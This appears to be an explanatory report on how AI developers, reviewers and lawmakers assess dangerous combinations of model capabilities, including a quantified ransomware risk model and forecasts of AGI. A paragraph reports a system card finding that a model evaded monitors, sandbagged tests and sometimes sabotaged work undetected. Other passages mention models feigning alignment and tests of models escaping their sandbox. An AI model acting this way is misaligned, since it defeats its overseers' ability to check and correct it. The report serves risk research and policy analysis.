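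A developer can remove an ability from its framework altogether, as OpenAI did with persuasion in 2025. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical level for content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interest. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. He reports the same assessment from OpenAI's own model o3, along with a recommendation to restore persuasion at least as a research category.

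OpenAI's argument is stronger for persuasion as a threat on its own than for persuasion as one of several abilities a threat requires. The company selects a field if it can trace a path from the ability to severe harm, measure the ability, and show that the harm is new and either immediate or impossible to prevent once under way. An ability that causes harm only in combination with others is likely to fail these criteria. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI now outperforms skilled people at persuasion, so a threat that depends on persuasion might be missing only the other abilities it requires.

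Safety tests also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring, an ability its cyber rating doesn't capture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. The system card also reports evidence that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security rules. If that evidence holds up, the danger comes from Astra's abilities rather than its tendencies. But a model with expert hacking skills is still more dangerous if it can hide from its monitors.

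OpenAI did take one combination of abilities into account. It required safeguards for Astra's use inside the company because of the model's cyber abilities and its ability to act autonomously. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes one result, an alignment test that Astra had to pass before staff could use it.

Meta's approach treats combinations of abilities more directly. It starts from a harmful outcome, describes a scenario that would cause it, and names abilities that would make the scenario possible. One scenario is the complete takeover of a well-protected company network through a chain of techniques, from breaking in to stealing data. The example ability is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. This ability is a narrow proxy for the scenario, since Mythos Preview solved most of AISI's expert-level challenges but at first usually failed to complete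 a whole attack.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2025) analyses each risk by where the model is deployed, where the threat comes from, and which ability enables it. Its seven risk areas include persuasion, self-replication and collusion, none of which has its own threshold in OpenAI's framework. It uses "red lines" for intolerable levels and "yellow lines" for early warnings. A developer could catch dangerous combinations of abilities by giving extra scrutiny to any model that crossed several yellow lines.

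### What reviewers found

Stelling and colleagues, from the organisation SaferAI, scored all twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, so part of the reason for the low scores is that companies don't copy one another's better ideas.

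Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or the steps that lead to harm. xAI set out five steps for designing a biological or chemical weapon with AI. No company published the probability or severity of its scenarios, and none committed to looking for kinds of risk it hadn't already thought of. Without published scenarios, outsiders can see the threshold but can't check whether it includes the right combination of abilities or whether the developer has overlooked a pathway to harm.

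Eight of the twelve also scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. With this wording, the small gains in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues might or might not count. Companies can also change the thresholds. xAI's draft framework included specific numbers, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds in July 2025. The final version, published the next month, no longer contained them.

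The review has acknowledged limits. It scored only what the companies wrote, so a company with strong practices and a thin document would do badly. It checked whether a process existed but not whether it was good. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates that ranked third, to write its framework. The review covers Anthropic's policy as it stood before version 3.0.

Its overall percentages are also aggregate scores, so they hide uneven results. Anthropic's 34% combines 49% for governance with 21% for analysing risk. Meta and Google DeepMind score almost the same, at 21% and 20%, but the AI Lab Watch project, which assesses more than the written frameworks, gave them 5% and 20%.

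*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) suggests why published scenarios are so rare. Most AI risk standards date from when systems were narrow and had a known purpose. The abilities of a general-purpose model depend on its instructions, its tools and the other systems it works with, so it is hard to list in advance what people might do with it. The paper reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Without a description of a misuse pathway, a company can't specify the full combination of abilities it requires.

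### Where general measures return

General ability still matters in practice, mainly because companies can't run every dangerous-capability test on every model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading developers, describes three common methods in *Frontier Capability Assessments*.

- A relative assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe enough.
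- A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model removes an obstacle that experts think is holding attackers back, such as a lack of laboratory skill.
- A threat simulation runs a large part of the attack from start to finish and measures how much the model helps.

The Forum suggests starting with relative assessments for weaker models and moving to more resource-intensive methods if the results are inconclusive. A bottleneck assessment relies on the "and" rule, and it fails if the experts have misidentified the bottleneck. A simulation doesn't require experts to identify the bottleneck, but it covers only the scenario the testers chose.

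For relative assessments, the Forum recommends tests that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, including mathematical reasoning and general knowledge. The comparison is sound if both models have the same tools and the new one is weaker on every ability that matters, because any pathway closed to the old model is then closed to the new one. A lower average doesn't guarantee that the new model is weaker on every ability. If the old model scored 50 for hacking and 60 for planning, and the new one scores 70 and 30, the average falls from 55 to 50 while the hacking score rises. The Forum accepts that two models can do equally well on general tests even when one has improved in a dangerous field. It also advises testing a model that gains a new ability useful in laboratory work, even if its general scores are below those of the leading models.

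OpenAI uses a general level for another purpose, deciding which models to monitor. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, it began to monitor all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools for models of "Sol capability or higher". Its strictest security rules apply instead to Astra and to cyber work. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. Because monitoring takes that much computing power, OpenAI needs a simple rule for which models to cover. A general level is reasonable when the worry is that an agent will exceed its instructions, since that could happen during almost any task. OpenAI admitted in the same announcement that it needed to go beyond its existing framework.

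By November 2026 the company was judging whether its combined protections were sufficient for a model's capabilities and access at each stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It trains its frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet, or contact agents they should not be able to reach. These exercises test hacking, planning and coordination together, which separate ratings of each ability can't do.

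Delaney and colleagues give general scores a smaller role. Their guide concerns models that companies use internally, sometimes for weeks before release. It treats danger as a combination of means, motive and opportunity. An AI system, or a malicious employee using one, must be able to cause the harm, be inclined to do so, and have the chance. As evidence of means, they recommend the Epoch Capabilities Index and hard benchmarks such as FrontierMath, arguing that older tests no longer separate the leading models. But they place these alongside separate measures of AI research, awareness of being tested, cyber-offence, persuasion and the ability to hide reasoning. The index is therefore one of several measures of means, which is itself only one of the three conditions for danger.

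They also warn that safety arguments based on missing abilities are the most likely to weaken over time. A developer that has shown only that its model can't hack well enough to be dangerous would need a new argument once a later model could. Evidence about what the model is inclined to do and what it has access to might last longer. However, evidence about its inclinations is hard to trust because models sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims.

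### Laws that sort by size

Lawmakers mostly use size to decide which developers have duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model based on criteria that include its number of parameters, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and number of users. California's SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of its duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues.

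Triggers based on computing power or revenue don't measure abilities, so they seem even cruder than an aggregate score, but they are more practical. A developer can work out how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, whereas testers need a working model to measure persuasion or hacking. The count costs almost nothing, and an auditor can check it against records of hardware and electricity use. A model that deliberately does badly on tests can't reduce the computing power that went into it. A revenue threshold is also easy to check, and it spares small firms the expense of compliance.

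The strongest defence of size thresholds is that they only decide which developers must look for danger. SB 53 requires covered developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, including those from a model that evades human oversight. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk they must assess. The law then relies on more specific tests, and a harmless model that crosses the size threshold creates some paperwork for its developer.

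This makes the specific tests very important, but the laws leave much of their content to the companies. Delaney and colleagues note that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to follow the plans they publish but set no minimum standard for those plans. In California, a company can be liable for up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a developer with vague thresholds has less to violate. OpenAI (2026) responded to the California and European rules with a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose risk categories include cyber-offence. It kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

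A size limit can also miss dangerous models. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments showed that a chatbot can become more persuasive without getting larger. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before. A revenue limit could similarly miss a model that a small company with few customers trained specifically for hacking. Both limits work best if dangerous abilities appear first in the richest companies' largest models, which has mostly been true of the cyber results so far.

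Delaney and colleagues propose a different test for internal models, based on whether a system poses more risk than any the same developer has already released. It might do so because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained with a new method that makes its aims harder to check. Under this test, a copy of a released model without its safety training would qualify for a new risk report, even though it has the same abilities as the original and took almost as much computing power to train.

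## Risk models and expert estimates: putting numbers on combined requirements

A company can use a threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but not to estimate how much harm an AI model would cause or how much of it the safeguards would prevent. SaferAI, which reviewed the companies' frameworks, has tried to estimate the harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. They object that companies usually test dangerous abilities in isolation and ignore how those abilities interact in an attack.

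### One ransomware attack, step by step

The model they describe most fully concerns a criminal gang of about ten people with about $1 million in resources. The gang breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in an internet-facing system, steals its data, encrypts the files and demands a ransom. The expected harm in a year is

number of gangs × attacks per gang × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

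If the gangs get no useful help from AI, the team's best estimates are 10 gangs making 200 attacks each a year, a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds, and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack, which comes to about $102 million a year.

The 6.4% comes from splitting the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. The team generally keeps a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. The list is therefore a capability conjunction in which each step has a probability instead of a threshold.

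| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Get in through the flaw | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Gather the valuable data | 90% |
| Keep in contact with the malware | 90% |
| Encrypt the files and block recovery | 80% |
| Explore the network, and send the data out | about 72% for both |
| Whole attack | 6.4% |

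The 72% is the figure needed to reach the team's total. The ransom is counted later, as part of the damage. About 30% of victims pay, at an average of $550,000, so a technically successful attack earns the gang about $165,000 on average. The victim's recovery costs another $650,000.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is less strict than the "and" rule with thresholds. If the gang's chance of getting in fell from 60% to 30% while its chance of running code rose from 50% to 100%, its overall chance of success would still be 6.4%. The total depends only on the geometric mean of the steps' probabilities, which is Fourati's formula with *p* = 0. A strength at one step can therefore make up for a weakness at another, unless some step has no chance of success. But help with a single step can't raise that step's probability above 100%. If the gang never failed to run its code and the other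 steps stayed the same, it would succeed 12.8% of the time instead of 6.4%.

The other inputs are rougher. To get its figure of 10 gangs, the team started with about 700 criminal groups that rent ransomware from larger operators. It estimated that about 200 were ten-person gangs, that 40% of those attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of that group both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the gangs left got in through software flaws. This assumes that having one of these traits doesn't change a gang's chance of having the next. The team's plausible range is 1 to 40 gangs and 75 to 500 attacks per gang, which gives between 75 and 20,000 attacks a year.

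The team checks its estimate against the gang's income. About 13 successes a year at $165,000 each would bring in $210,000 per member before costs, which seems plausible. But the groups that worked with LockBit, a large ransomware operation, averaged only about three victims a year each, which suggests the estimate may be too high. Many of those groups were probably one or two people, though, and many victims don't disclose attacks.

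### From a benchmark score to a probability

It is harder to estimate how these numbers change when the gang has a capable AI. Nobody has measured how a benchmark score affects a gang's success, so the team asks experts. It first tried this on a single step, creating and deploying working malware. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group has a 25% chance of succeeding at this step without AI. The experts then considered five hacking puzzles from Cybench, which the fastest human teams had solved in times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they estimated the group's chance if that was the hardest one its AI could solve.

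They estimated the chance at 30% to 35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve nearly everything in Cybench. Only seven experts answered for all five puzzles, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misread the question.

The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates differed widely. For a puzzle that had taken the fastest team about four hours, the final estimates were 60%, 55% and 60% in one group, and 33% and 33% in the other. The higher group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The lower group thought that real malware work involves messy, connected problems, and that solving isolated puzzles is little evidence of skill at it. If nothing else in the attack changed, the chance of success would rise by a factor of 2.3 under the higher group's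 estimates and 1.3 under the lower group's.

Some of the agreement within each group came from discussion, after which one member of the higher group raised their estimate from 40% to 55%. In the lower group, one expert's estimate for the easiest puzzle fell from 75% to 30%. The disagreement between the groups is more informative than the average because it identifies a question that an uplift trial with hackers could settle.

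#### Predicting a negotiator from a codebreaker

For the ransomware model, nine experts estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. Each expert made all 50 estimates twice, with a discussion in between. Each quantity depended on one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of real software flaws from programs that pay people to report them.

Neither benchmark tests extortion. The team used Cybench for that step because it includes cryptography, and good encryption might strengthen the gang's position. Experts disagreed about whether an AI that excels at hacking would also be good at getting a company to pay. Some argued that abilities rose together in earlier models, so a good coder was also a good negotiator, but that training by reward has weakened the link. This is part of the dispute over whether test scores reflect one ability or several, and here it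 affects the expected ransom. Others doubted that AI would help at all, since companies' policies often decide whether they pay and police negotiators would be far better than AI. The claim about negotiators looks weaker now that AI has beaten champion debaters in experiments, though a company with a firm policy may not be open to argument.

The experts also disagreed about the number of gangs. Several thought that technical skill was not the main barrier to entry. LockBit, for example, required new partners to deposit one bitcoin, which AI can't supply. Across the study, estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs varied much more than estimates of probabilities, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. (Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which may partly explain this.)

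Uneven abilities cause a problem even before the experts begin. The method ranks each benchmark's tasks from easiest to hardest and assumes that an AI can solve every task up to a certain point, but real models skip some easy tasks and solve some hard ones. An agent using OpenAI's o3 model solved BountyBench tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. To place it on the scale, the team added those ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks. The risk model splits the attack into separate steps, but it still bases several of them on a single score that hides the agent's strengths and weaknesses.

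#### What the numbers can bear

The team used human experts only for the ransomware model. For the other eight models, it used five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the ransomware model, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and multiplying the estimates together gave an increase in total harm that was in some cases less than a tenth of the human experts' figure.

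In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without it. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, it was lower. The simulated experts' estimates allowed for AI tools hindering skilled attackers, and their ranges were narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and defenders don't adapt.

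The team treated an AI that could reliably solve all the tasks in both benchmarks as a future possibility, and the experts were least certain about this part of the scale. Mythos Preview has since reached the top of Cybench, so part of that scenario has already happened.

### Why separate probabilities can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a threat requires planning, hacking and persuasion, and an analyst thinks next year's best model has a 50% chance of reaching the required level in each. The chance that it reaches all three depends on how correlated those outcomes are, as with an agent's results on the separate stages of an attack.

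| Assumption | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| The three always come together | 50% |
| The model is equally likely to be strong (90% chance of each ability) or weak (10% chance of each) | 36.5% |
| Four equally likely cases: only planning, only hacking, only persuasion, or all three | 25% |
| The three are independent | 12.5% |
| Four equally likely cases: planning and hacking, planning and persuasion, hacking and persuasion, or none | 0% |

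In all five rows, each ability is 50% likely. The strong-or-weak case is probably closest to what the benchmark studies suggest, and in that case the true chance is almost three times the 12.5% an analyst would get by multiplying.

In each of the three lowest rows, any two abilities occur together exactly 25% of the time, as they would by chance, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the chance of having all three abilities is 25%, 12.5% or zero, depending on the row. Studies that report only pairwise correlations can't distinguish these cases, which matters because few threats require just two abilities.

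The error from multiplying probabilities as if they were independent grows with the length of the list. If ten conditions are each 80% likely, multiplying them gives 11%, but the true figure could be as high as 80%. An analyst can also lower the estimate without learning anything new, by splitting one requirement into several, so a long and careful list can give false reassurance. For example, someone who thinks a model has a 50% chance of being able to plan an attack might divide planning into five skills, rate each at 80%, multiply them and get 33%.

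The standard remedy is to ask for conditional probabilities, the chance of each ability given that the model already has the ones before it. In the strong-or-weak case these are 50%, 82% and 89%, which multiply to the correct 36.5%. The later figures are high because a model that has passed the first test is probably one of the strong ones. Murray and colleagues do this by asking experts for the chance of each step given success in the previous one.

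Estimating the chance of success at a late step in an attack is hard, because the expert has to picture only the gangs that have already got in, run their code and become administrators. These gangs are more skilled than average, so an expert who pictures the average gang will give estimates that are too low at every later step.

An expert who gives a high estimate for one factor also tends to give high estimates for the others. Suppose one expert thinks AI will triple both the number of gangs and their success rate, and another thinks it will change neither. Averaging each factor first gives 2 × 2, a fourfold increase in harm. Multiplying each expert's factors first and then averaging gives (9 + 1) / 2, a fivefold increase. The team uses the second method, drawing all the factors in each simulated run from one expert.

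Dependence has the opposite effect on alternative pathways. If a harm has two pathways, each with a 12.5% chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 23% if they are independent but 12.5% if they always open together. An analyst who assumes independence everywhere will therefore tend to underestimate the chance that each pathway is open and overestimate how much extra pathways add to the risk. These errors partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

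### Bands instead of points

With this much uncertainty, an exact percentage can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes using broad bands instead, such as orders of magnitude. Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of each sequence of failures that could damage a reactor's core.

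Wisakanto and colleagues explain why the usual engineering method of combining the failure rates of a machine's parts doesn't work for AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into components with known failure rates, and an AI system can find a route to failure that the analyst didn't include. The researchers therefore start from features of the system, such as its abilities, its knowledge and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. Assessors record their evidence and assumptions at each stage, so that others can see which of them a disputed estimate depends on.

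Ranges convey uncertainty better than single numbers, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If an analyst knows each of the four factors in the ransomware model to within a factor of three, the total could be up to 81 times too high or too low. That estimate could still distinguish a risk of thousands of dollars from one of billions, but it couldn't show whether a new model had doubled the risk.

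Their method also ends with a report card that combines the results. Combining at this point is easier to defend than averaging test scores, because the analyst is adding up expected harms. A dollar of damage from ransomware is the same amount as a dollar of damage from fraud, whereas a point of memory and a point of mathematics have no common unit. (Deaths and dollars are harder to add.)

### Gates and ladders

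Both methods need to specify who is attacking. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, gives a simple way to picture this. It defines a gate as the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment, access and people. Every actor already has some of the rungs and AI may add others, so the important measure is how far the actor still has to climb. A gate's height represents how hard the harm is to bring about, and is unrelated to how bad it would be.

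The same model can therefore bring one actor to the point of meeting all the requirements and leave another far short. AI can explain how to enrich uranium, but it can't give an ordinary person centrifuges. A state that already has nuclear engineers and a civilian programme may lack only specialised knowledge, which AI could help with. In biology, CSIS describes researchers who used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The work took experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it shows how AI can help a skilled team but is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

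The ladder picture is a little misleading, because each rung added to a real ladder brings the climber closer to the top. Under the "and" rule, a group with an excellent AI and no uranium is as unable to build a bomb as a group with neither. CSIS avoids this problem by advising testers to record which bottleneck the model weakens and which physical constraints remain. It also asks how much the model changes an attack's speed, scale, reliability and concealment, and whether the same ability would help defenders.

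Analysts who put such results into a staged model have to distinguish odds from probabilities. CSIS reports AISI's finding on virus-recovery protocols as 4.7 times the *odds* of success, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Transformer had described the same result as making success almost five times as likely. If 20% of people with only the internet wrote a workable protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of those with AI did. An analyst who multiplied the 20% by 4.7 instead would enter 94% and conclude that AI had practically removed the obstacle.

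### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

Murray and colleagues had to guess what a cryptography puzzle implies about extortion because nothing connected the two. A method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels) might help because it describes tasks by what they require. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) have language models rate each question from a collection of public benchmarks against a fixed set of written scales, each covering a kind of reasoning or knowledge. The ratings make up the question's demand profile, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes as the requirements a fully competent solver must satisfy to answer correctly. A demand profile is close to a capability conjunction for a single question.

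Testers then run a model on the whole collection and measure how its success rate changes as each demand rises. This gives the model a profile on the same scales. They also train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from a question's demands whether the model will answer it correctly. The assessor learns from the results how demands combine, so testers don't have to decide in advance whether strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another.

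ADeLe predicts a model's results on individual questions, which is harder than predicting its average score. A benchmark score of 70% gives every question the same 70% chance, while an assessor using ADeLe can pick out the questions the model will probably get wrong. The ratings describe the questions themselves, so they stay the same when a better model comes out. But even very accurate predictions on benchmark questions would be only indirect evidence about attacks, which last for hours and in which each step starts from the results of the one before.

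Analysts could rate the abilities that each step of the ransomware attack demands for a particular kind of target. Extortion would presumably score high for understanding other people and low for cryptography. The analysts would then look at the model's results on questions with similar demands. Experts could also discuss what a step requires more easily than a bare percentage.

The scales cover only thinking and knowledge, so they leave out the bitcoin deposit, the laboratory and the uranium. The ratings assume one competent solver, but an attacker may have an easier way to succeed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared their discoveries, and none of them needed every ability. An assessor also has to learn from many successes and failures. Benchmarks supply these easily, but AISI's cyber ranges, the closest thing to complete attacks, have so far produced only a few dozen runs. And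 a profile of abilities doesn't show whether the system would attempt the attack, which is why *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* argues for measuring propensities as well. The method looks most useful for single steps that resemble a test question, such as finding a flaw in a piece of code.

### What an AGI forecast is a forecast of

Many people instead ask experts when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in spring 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert chose 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) chose 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who gave both of the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40%.

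The panel counts an AI as AGI if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so the AGI date is the date AI masters the last such occupation. A threat usually requires a much shorter list of abilities, and it becomes possible when AI reaches the last of them. Suppose AI reaches the required level in persuasion in 2026, in hacking in 2027 and in long-term planning in 2032, and masters the last occupation in 2050. An attack that needs all three abilities becomes possible in 2032, or in 2027 if a human partner does the planning, but the AGI date is 2050 in both cases.

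The year 2050 is not a safe outer limit either. By then, on this definition, AI would have every professional skill that can be used at a desk, so any pathway that needs only those skills would be open. But a pathway that also requires manual work, materials that are hard to get or abilities beyond those of any professional could stay closed for years after AGI. Relying on the AGI date for such threats could cause a false alarm.

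The forecast also requires AI to meet every item on a very long list, so it has the same problem as the three abilities. If AI had a 99% chance of being able to do each of 100 occupations by 2040, the chance that it could do all of them would be 37% if the occupations were independent and 99% if AI became able to do them all together. Two forecasters could therefore agree about each occupation separately and still give very different dates for AGI. If one underlying ability determines performance in every occupation, as in Epoch AI's "deep" world, AI will master the last occupation soon after the others, and the AGI date will be close to the dates of many threats. If each ability needs separate work, those dates could be decades apart.
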